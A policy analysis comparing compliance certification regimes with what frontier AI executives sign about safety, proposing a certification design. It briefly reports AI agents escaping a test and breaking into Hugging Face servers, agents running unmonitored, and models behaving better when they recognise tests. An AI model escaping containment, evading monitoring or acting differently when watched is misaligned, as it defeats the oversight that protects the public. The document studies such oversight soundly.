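The evidence is better for promises made before a task. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* describes a test of 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the United States and Britain. Participants earned money in an online game and paid "tax" on the income they reported. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of income people reported, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

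The average gain across all the oaths was 3.9 points, according to a summary by the business school IESE. Participants reported about 86 percent of their income overall, so most of them were fairly honest already. Oaths with specific wording worked best.

Other experiments point the same way, with smaller or less certain effects:

- *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations. If you picked one person who took an oath and one who didn't, the first would be the more honest of the two about 54 percent of the time. In one of the studies, the oath made people less honest.
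- In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages in a game fell from 56 to 41 percent when future managers could sign an oath. That drop could be chance, but the share of people who were honest in both rounds more than tripled, which is very unlikely to be.

The conditions in these games differ greatly from those in a billing department. A participant decides whether to lie about his own score for a few dollars, minutes after promising not to, while a manager signs once a year about the work of hundreds of people, often after a lawyer has edited the statement. Her main problem may be that she doesn't know whether the statement is true, which an oath can't fix.

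An annual certification could still work partly as a promise. A manager who signs in January that compliance is part of her job is also reminded of it for the year ahead. OIG could test this cheaply by having managers sign a specific commitment at the start of each reporting period, such as "I will report any false claim within five days of learning that it is wrong."

### Senior managers at British banks

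Britain has relied more on the duty to inquire. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers escaped blame because nobody could establish who was responsible for what. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required each senior manager at a bank to have a statement of responsibilities, which lists for regulators the parts of the business that the manager answers for.

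When the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for the area involved if he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers don't have to certify every year that their area complies with the law. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this before the regime began, so regulators have to prove that the manager didn't take them.

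Ignorance is a much weaker defense here than under OIG's certifications. A manager who didn't know about a problem can still be liable if a reasonable person in the same job would have found it. That gives managers a reason to ask questions and keep records of the answers.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95 percent of survey respondents said the regime was improving behavior. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because banks were describing their own conduct to their regulator and the evaluation had no comparison group.

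Penalties have been rare, but in 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts afterwards. The PRA found that Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. The PRA didn't have to prove that he expected the system to fail. Under OIG's wording, a manager who had honestly believed the supplier could probably have signed a truthful certification.

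In 2019 Barclays sent the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's main financial regulators, a letter that understated how close Jes Staley, then its chief executive, had been to Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had approved the statement. The FCA fined him and banned him from senior jobs in finance, and in June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million. The statement was specific enough for investigators to compare it with his emails.

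In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed making the regime cheaper to run. Fewer senior appointments would need advance approval, and banks could update the statements of responsibilities less often. The Treasury also wanted to remove from legislation the separate rule that banks certify each year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps. They would probably do little harm to the most important mechanism, as long as the statements stay accurate enough to show who was in charge when something went wrong.

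### Facebook and the Justice Department

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers must separately certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. Anyone who signs a false certification can face civil or criminal penalties.

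The order also requires an independent assessor to examine the program. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in it, and proposed stricter terms. The company disputed the FTC's case, and the FTC did not accuse Zuckerberg of certifying falsely. Outsiders cannot tell whether the certifications made him ask harder questions. But the FTC's public case drew on the assessor's findings, much as OIG can learn more from an IRO's report than from a clean certification by management.

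The Justice Department's certifications, announced in 2022, come at the end of a criminal settlement. The chief executive and chief compliance officer certify that the compliance program is reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations. Officials said they wanted to give compliance officers more influence. An opinion article in Governance Intelligence predicts that because leaders of global companies can't know enough themselves, they will have to rely on employees' statements, which will produce the same chains of sub-certifications as Sarbanes-Oxley did.

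There doesn't seem to be any published study of whether either scheme has changed conduct. The Justice Department's version also has a weakness in its timing. A compliance officer who has to sign a certification in three years can remind colleagues of the deadline throughout the settlement, but has the most influence just before it, when it is too late to rebuild a bad program.

### What happens when someone refuses

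The evidence on whether having to certify gives executives bargaining power consists mostly of individual cases. Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's finance chiefs, testified that he at first refused to sign the sworn statement in August 2002, then let his colleagues talk him into it. He went to the authorities the following March. Having to sign forced him to choose, but refusing didn't stop the fraud, because the people he could bargain with were running it.

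Refusing to certify works better if someone outside management learns of the refusal. Law.asia's *Liability for information disclosure by independent directors* describes a Chinese rule that lets directors and executives have their objections to a company's periodic report published even if the company refuses to disclose them. Independent directors at 23 or more listed companies abstained or voted against a report because they couldn't vouch for it, and regulators penalized none of them.

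That is a small number in a country with thousands of listed companies, and it doesn't show whether the reports improved. Still, these directors objected, which signers at large American companies almost never did in 2002. They had a lawful way to do so, and investors would learn of the objection.

### Where a signature is likely to help

Personal honesty has the best experimental support of the four mechanisms, though the effects are small. It is most likely to work when people make a specific promise in advance about something they control. It can have little effect when an executive certifies in good faith work he has never seen.

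The duty to inquire is probably more useful in a large company, though nobody has measured its effect well. It needs a rule that holds signers responsible for what they should have checked, and an outsider who can test the result. The Abarca case shows that a regulator can enforce such a rule without proving that the signer lied.

A compliance officer's bargaining power depends on what happens if she refuses to sign. Her refusal is a real threat if she can go to the board or the regulator and keep her job. If the chief executive can replace her with someone who will sign, the certification requirement may select for people who don't ask questions.

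Fear of liability is the least supported explanation for any effect certification has at current levels of enforcement. Long prison terms may frighten executives who don't know how seldom the government uses them, but experienced lawyers can tell them. A regulator would probably do better to impose modest penalties quickly and often on signers who failed to check what they certified than to threaten ten years in prison and almost never prosecute.

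## What AI company executives and directors sign about safety now

No US federal, California, New York or European Union law requires a named executive or director of a frontier AI developer to certify that its models are safe. These laws also don't require anyone to certify that the company follows its safety framework, meaning its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The company makes the statements these laws require and pays any penalties if they are false. Executives and directors come closest to signing for safety when their company first sells shares to the public, because securities law makes them personally liable for what the company tells investors.

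### California and New York

The main US statute is the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model. About every three months, it must also tell a state agency how it assesses the risks from using its models internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

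A company that makes a materially false or misleading statement about these risks, or about whether it follows its framework, can owe up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general enforces the penalty (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The maximum is 20 times what OIG can charge for a false certification, but the companies are also much larger. One million dollars is about 0.001 percent of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026).

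Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while the bill was pending, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. They also exempted a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption protects a company less than OIG's knowledge qualifier protects a manager. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but hardly tested it would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

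California also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must share these reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but directors don't have to sign anything. Developers may withhold a report from an officer or director accused in it. OIG's 2026 text has no similar exception for complaints about the compliance officer.

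New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 brought the act much closer to California's law. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk (2026). None of these is a personal certification, though someone will presumably have to sign the filings. A company that makes a false statement could owe up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

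New York may still be the most likely place for a certification to appear. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department supervises banks and insurers and already makes most of them file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer. In it, they either certify that the company materially complied with the department's rules or admit which rules it broke and say when it will fix the problem. If they certify compliance, they must keep the records that prove it.

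Nobody has tested whether the department's new authority extends to a similar rule for AI. Certifications under such a rule would also have less independent verification than OIG's, because the final act omits the third-party audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

### The EU and federal law

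The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Most show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a company sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The company must also assign responsibility for risk at each level, including oversight by the board or a similar body. This makes it easier to find out later who was in charge, as in Britain's regime for senior bankers, but the code doesn't require those people to certify anything.

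The Commission can fine a developer, including for giving misleading information in response to a request. The fine falls on the company and can reach 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The AI Act does require a signature for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A company that sells one must draw up a declaration that the system complies with the Act, including the name, job and signature of the person who signs on the company's behalf. The company takes responsibility for the declaration. The EU evidently has no objection in principle to a named signer, but it doesn't require one from the companies that build the most capable models.

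The US Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law by the end of March 2026, when Cooley described the states as leading. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the administration can challenge one in court. When six AI companies signed a safety accord with the president in September 2026, they still described legislation as something for the future. Ortutay reported in November that some investors feared a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027.

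### The officer's statement in SB 1047

California came close to requiring a personal certification in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The version that passed the state Senate that May would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year that the developer complied with the bill. The officer would have signed under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California, and submitted the certification to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

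The startup investor Y Combinator and other opponents argued that AI developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how someone would misuse their software. Wiener replied that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers would not be a crime.

Wiener was right about the law. His opponents exaggerated, but they also had a more reasonable worry. Nobody can be certain what a new model might enable, and a prosecutor might treat an engineer's judgment call as a lie. The Justice Department's case against John Holland, the former Tenet executive, lasted more than eight years without a verdict on what he knew when he certified.

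In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury penalty and the new agency. He said opponents had misrepresented the perjury provision, and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying to the government. The bill still required a senior officer to sign the statement, which would now go to the attorney general.

The final text of SB 1047 also required the officer to describe how he or she had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and any outsiders the officer relied on. This requirement was probably more useful than the threat of prison, because it would have given investigators a written account to compare with emails and test records. Managers who certify under OIG's agreements don't have to state what they checked, and directors state only that they made a "reasonable inquiry."

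Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly because the bill regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not criticize the officer's statement, so the veto is weak evidence that certification was politically impossible.

But Wiener's new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, did not require the signature. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the Assembly's analysis. No later bill requiring a personal certification seems to have come as close to becoming law as SB 1047.

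### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has the most prominent signatories of any AI safety document. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The company leaders were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

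They agreed that each company should have four layers of protection, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
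- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

This arrangement looks a lot like a CIA, with the auditor in place of the independent review organization. It is stricter in one respect, because OIG requires only one independent director. But the executives signed a promise about what their companies would do, and the terms quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) don't require an officer or director to certify later that the company did it.

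In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

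The Accord's commitments are voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The government also has no stated right to reject a company's auditor, whereas OIG can reject an independent review organization.

A personal promise can still affect how someone behaves, as the Dutch accountants' oath did. But that oath had no effect when a chief executive took it, and most of the people who signed the Accord run their companies. Less than two months after Huang signed, Ortutay reported that he had been ousted, so Nvidia's board or new management will have to keep his promise.

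The Accord may have more legal force in California than in Washington. If a large developer publicly declared that its controls met the Accord's standards when they didn't, the attorney general could argue that the company had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 would then allow a penalty. A company can avoid that risk by saying very little, and the Accord doesn't require it to publish the committee's conclusions.

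### Who approves a release

The companies' own frameworks name more decision-makers than the laws do. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes risk reports that explain how dangerous its models are and why it is continuing to develop and release them. In some cases, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this applies when the decision to go ahead rests partly on "marginal" risk, roughly the danger the model adds to what other companies' models already create.

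GovAI, a research group, describes this as a special case, so the board apparently doesn't have to vote on every report. Anthropic must use an outside reviewer only if the model is highly capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's policy changelog.

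At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The committee can also delay a major release until the company resolves the committee's concerns, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit.

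In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The new arrangement could work just as well, but the change shows how quickly a list of responsible people can go out of date. OIG's 2012 agreement with Orthofix solved this problem by requiring a signer for every relevant unit.

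Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies. The company has several, including a safety council for highly capable AI, but the framework doesn't make a particular person responsible for the final decision.

An approval also differs from a certification because it is a decision, and even a reckless decision can't be false. If a leader certified that the company had run every test its framework requires, an investigator could check that claim against the test records. None of the three companies' published rules appears to require such a certification from the people who approve a release. The companies also don't routinely publish their boards' minutes, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly a committee questioned the safety staff before approving a release.

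California gives these rules some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework requires the board's approval and the company releases a model without that approval, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less in its framework.

### Anthropic's registration statement

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to file a registration statement with the SEC. Anthropic's took effect on November 18, 2026, according to its pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). In the weeks before, the company had rewritten a passage about one of its safety thresholds.

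Anthropic's policy treats the threshold as met if the company observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, and AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing.

| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
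| November 2 | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterward |
| November 10 | It had determined that it met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public seems to have first learned of an important safety decision from a document written for investors. Legal liability probably helped prompt the disclosure, because lawyers who review a registration statement look for anything the company knows and hasn't disclosed.

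The independent evaluator METR had added to the pressure on November 5 by publishing its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97.

This statement would be hard to certify. With a factor of 1.97, honest experts can disagree about whether the threshold is two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The November determination depends on forecasts, some of which METR could not publish because Anthropic had redacted them. Investors also don't know who at Anthropic made the determination.

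### Who is liable for a registration statement

The Securities Act requires signatures on a registration statement from the company, its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief accounting officer, and at least a majority of its directors. Directors often authorize an officer to sign amendments for them, so Anthropic's directors may not have personally signed the version that announced the threshold.

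If a registration statement contains a false statement that matters to investors, or leaves out something needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue everyone who signed it and every director, including directors who didn't sign it. The investors don't have to prove that anyone lied. An officer or director can escape liability by showing that he or she made a reasonable investigation and had good reason to believe the statement was true. The company doesn't have that defense.

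This is almost the reverse of OIG's knowledge qualifier, because a director who didn't investigate is worse off than one who did. Directors may also have to pay personally. After the accounting fraud at WorldCom, its former outside directors agreed in 2005 to pay more than $20 million of their own money to settle a case that included claims over the company's registration statements. Such payments are rare, since insurance normally covers directors.

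The possible damages are also far larger than any penalty in a CIA. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, so if a false statement made them worthless, investors could in theory claim up to $81 billion. A signer who willfully makes a false statement can go to prison for up to five years.

A statement about safety is often an opinion, which makes it harder to challenge. In the leading case, Omnicare, a nursing-home pharmacy company, told investors it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can be misleading if the company omits important facts about how it reached the opinion, such as never having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, an AI company that told investors it believed its safeguards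 were adequate could be liable if it didn't disclose that it had hardly tested them.

Securities law protects investors, which limits its use for public safety. If a false safety statement endangered the public without lowering the share price, investors would have no losses to recover. Securities law also encourages companies to describe risks in general terms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's original filing played down the danger from AI and made the company sound as much as possible like a normal one.

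### What executives certify after the listing

Anthropic's chief executive and chief financial officer will soon have to sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. If the company's financial year matches the calendar year, they will sign them by the end of March 2027, when the annual report is due. Executives at Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have signed them for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. OpenAI is the only company in the Accord whose executives don't yet have to sign them, and Ortutay reports that it doesn't plan to list before next year.

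The two officers' certifications cover the company's accounts and also its "disclosure controls," the procedures that get information to senior management in time to include it in reports to investors. Those procedures should alert management to any safety problem serious enough to belong in a report.

The SEC has applied this rule to problems unrelated to accounting. In 2021 the title insurer First American paid about $488,000 because its executives had made public statements about a security flaw without knowing that their staff had found it months earlier. In 2023 the game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million, partly because it had no system for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct and judging whether investors needed to know about them. The SEC didn't charge the executives who had signed the certifications in either case. An AI company whose safety team found a dangerous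 flaw and never told the chief executive could face a similar case.

Liability also weakens after the first sale of shares. Investors who sue over a later annual or quarterly report usually have to prove that someone lied or was reckless. Companies also get some legal protection for forecasts that they don't get in a first public offering. So Anthropic's directors had the strongest legal reason to check its safety statements in November 2026, and they will have less reason each year unless the company sells more shares through a new registration statement.

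### How these statements compare with a CIA

Under corporate integrity agreements, health care directors have to state whether the compliance program works, and managers have to certify compliance in their own departments. Nobody at a frontier AI developer has to sign a similar statement about safety. The documents they do sign personally are either promises, like the Accord, or reports to investors.

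| Statement | Who makes it | What it covers | Who receives it | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA board resolution | Every director | Whether the compliance program is effective | OIG | Up to $50,000 and possible exclusion, for the company |
| CIA management certification | Named managers | Whether their departments comply | The company and OIG | Same |
| CIA report certification | Chief executive and compliance officer | Whether the report is accurate and the company complies with the CIA | OIG | Same |
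| SB 53 framework and reports | The company | Catastrophic risks and how it manages them | The public and the state | Up to $1 million per violation, for the company |
| RAISE Act filings, from 2027 | The company | Similar to SB 53 | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the company |
| EU framework and model reports | The company | Systemic risks and how it reduces them | The AI Office | Up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, for the company |
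| SB 1047 statement (vetoed) | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Whether the company complies, and how the signer checked | California's attorney general | A civil penalty |
| White House Accord | Six executives, once | A promise of controls, audits and board oversight | The president and the public | None |
| Approvals under company frameworks | Company leaders, and sometimes the board | Whether to go ahead with a model | Mostly people inside the company | None for the approval itself |
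| Registration statement | Senior officers and most directors | Anything important to investors, including safety risks | The SEC and investors | Damages, which signers and directors may owe personally; prison if willful |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certifications | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The report to investors and the controls behind it | The SEC and investors | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison if willful |

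## How to write a safety certification for an AI company

A useful safety certification would require signers to list what they checked and what went wrong, and to separate these facts from their judgment of how dangerous the company's models are, because investigators can verify the facts much more easily. OIG's 2026 text handles exceptions fairly well, but it requires too little checking for a technology that even its developers don't fully understand.

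### What the signer certifies

The signer could certify that the company followed its procedures, that its safety report is accurate, or that the risk from its models is below some level.

Procedures are the easiest to check. If a safety framework requires testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before each release, the records should show whether anyone ran the test. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

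An executive who certified compliance before and after that change would have signed the same sentence about two different sets of promises. A certification should therefore name the version of the framework it covers and list every rule the company has loosened since the previous certification.

Certifying that a report is accurate catches other faults. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a no. Anyone certifying the report's accuracy would have had to find and correct that error. But METR's larger complaints were about faults that an accurate report can still have: the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and the argument overlooked the possibility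 that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

The public most wants to know the level of risk, which is also the hardest thing to certify. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, thinks the more urgent task is to produce and publish much more evidence.

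A year without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the signers were right. Suppose AI companies publish ten risk reports a year, and the signers of each certify that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 percent. If the true chance were 5 percent per report, there would still be about a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of a year without one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its claims with different degrees of confidence. For example, it says the training of the models it covers was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment throughout their behavior. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One reader might take "somewhat unlikely" to mean a 15 percent chance and another 40 percent. An executive can honestly sign such a claim as a judgment, with the reasons attached, but not as a fact.

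So the certification should state facts about procedures and the report, and give the risk level separately as an opinion. This answers much of Cotra's objection, provided the company must also hand over the evidence behind the opinion.

### Who signs

The Dutch accountants' oath had no effect on chief executives, and an AI company's chief executive probably doesn't supervise its safety tests closely. The people who run that work should therefore sign too, each certifying facts they can check.

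| Signer | What this person can vouch for |
|---|---|
| Head of training | What the company trained the model on and rewarded it for, and where this broke its own rules |
| Head of security | Who could copy or alter the model, and every known break-in |
| Head of evaluation | Which tests staff ran on which version, and all the results |
| Head of deployment | Whether monitoring and filters covered every use, including use inside the company |
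| Chief executive | The decision to go ahead, and whose advice he or she rejected |
| Each director | His or her own inquiry, and a judgment of the overall risk |

Two problems from the August report, listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, show why the signers' jobs matter. Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and in one instance AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. The head of training could answer for the first problem and the head of deployment for the second. A chief executive who signed for both might have learned of them only from a draft of the report.

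The head of evaluation is the person most likely to be scapegoated because, like a compliance officer, they collect the written warnings. So they should certify only the tests and their results, and the executive who decides to release the model should certify that decision. An executive who rejects a warning should have to write down why. This could lead some executives to press for milder warnings, so the company should attach the original results.

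Directors' signatures are worth less when a founder controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who refuses to sign. The wording of a certification can't prevent that, but a regulator can make the refusal hard to hide. It can require the director to report the refusal to it directly, and bar the replacement from certifying the months before he or she joined. The founder should also have to sign personally, because he or she has the most power.

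Each director should also certify his or her own inquiry, which the resolution that HHS-OIG requires doesn't make them do.

### How much the signer has to check

Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The personal blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk.

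A head of deployment who did not know about the gap could have truthfully certified the classifiers at any time during those eleven months if the certification included OIG's knowledge qualifier. Without the qualifier, the certification would have been false, even if signed in good faith. After one prosecution for such a mistake, careful people would refuse to sign, and the company might fill the job with someone less careful.

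A better solution is to list the checks that each signer must carry out and allow no qualifier about whether he or she did them. For a head of deployment, the list might include:

- sending banned requests through every product each month to see whether the classifiers catch them
- comparing the list of running AI agents with the list of monitored ones
- reading a random sample of the conversations that the monitoring software flagged
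- asking the outside evaluator what it would examine if it had more time.

If the monthly requests had covered the affected products, the gap would probably have lasted weeks instead of eleven months. The signer could then certify that the controls worked "as far as these checks show." Skipping a check would make that certification false, so the wording wouldn't protect a signer who deliberately avoided finding out.

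A fixed list of checks is weak because people stop when they reach the end of it. The company's models may also behave better when they recognize a test, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report that this may happen more often than it believes. The outside evaluator should therefore be able to add checks each time, including some the company doesn't hear about in advance.

Signers should also disclose when they relied on AI. Anthropic's report includes a review by its own AI, Claude, of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review could find mistakes, but a model that was hiding something would be a poor judge of an argument that it was hiding nothing. OIG already requires health care companies to disclose when they use generative AI in their annual reports, and the case for disclosure is stronger when the AI is also the subject of the report.

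### How to record exceptions

New York's cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers is the best existing model for letting a company admit failure. When the state's Department of Financial Services introduced the rule in 2017, a company could file only a certification that it complied. The department added an alternative in 2023, and the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must now sign either a certification of compliance or an acknowledgment of noncompliance by April 15 each year.

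| | Certification | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|
| What it states | The company materially complied with the rule during the previous calendar year | The company did not materially comply with all of the rule |
| What the signers need | Records sufficient to demonstrate compliance | A list of the sections the company broke, and the nature and extent of each failure |
| What happens next | The company keeps the records for five years | The same, and the company gives a timetable for the repairs or confirms that it has finished them |

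The department has punished companies for improper certifications. In 2022, the cruise company Carnival agreed to pay $5 million over several security failures, including a lack of multi-factor authentication. The department found that these failures made Carnival's certifications for 2018 through 2020 improper. The payment was 100 times OIG's maximum penalty for a false certification, though it also covered the security failures themselves. It came from the company rather than from the people who signed the certifications.

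The New York rule still has two faults that an AI version should avoid. The word "materially" lets a company decide that a failure is too small to mention, and the choice between two forms makes the company give one answer for a long list of duties. OIG avoids the second fault by letting managers sign and list their exceptions below. An AI certification could use that layout, require the detail that New York does, and also require the company to state whether it will keep using the model until it fixes the problem.

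A cautious company might list 200 trivial exceptions to hide the two that matter. The signers should rank the exceptions by importance, and the outside evaluator should comment on the ranking. The regulator should promise not to penalize anyone for listing an exception, though it could still act on the underlying violation.

None of this helps if the people who know about a problem are afraid to report it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation found they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

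Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate how a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the way people discussed the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

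Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But an employee who read both might well hesitate before telling an outside evaluator anything important. A certification scheme could reduce this uncertainty with a few rules:

- The company and the evaluator agree in writing on what staff may discuss, and the evaluator keeps trade secrets confidential.
- Any employee can send a written disagreement to the evaluator and the independent directors without a manager or lawyer editing it.
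- If the company dismisses a signer or someone who has sent a disagreement, it gives the regulator its reasons within five days, and the regulator can interview the person.

These rules would also help an employer with a legitimate complaint, because an employee would have little excuse for sharing something outside the agreed limits.

Lawyers could still advise staff to raise doubts only by phone. Each department head could partly address this by asking staff in writing what the certification leaves out and attaching the answers to it. If a department of 80 people sends no answers, the evaluator should interview a few of them.

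### Who checks

METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much an outside check depends on its terms. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, and did not try to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their work as relatively lightweight. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

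| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of capability testing, among other evidence | Review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact the review, though it did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data | Redact confidential information, which removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

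Greater access gave METR more evidence Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing from the published version, but readers couldn't check its reasoning. Giving a regulator the unredacted version could solve part of this problem.

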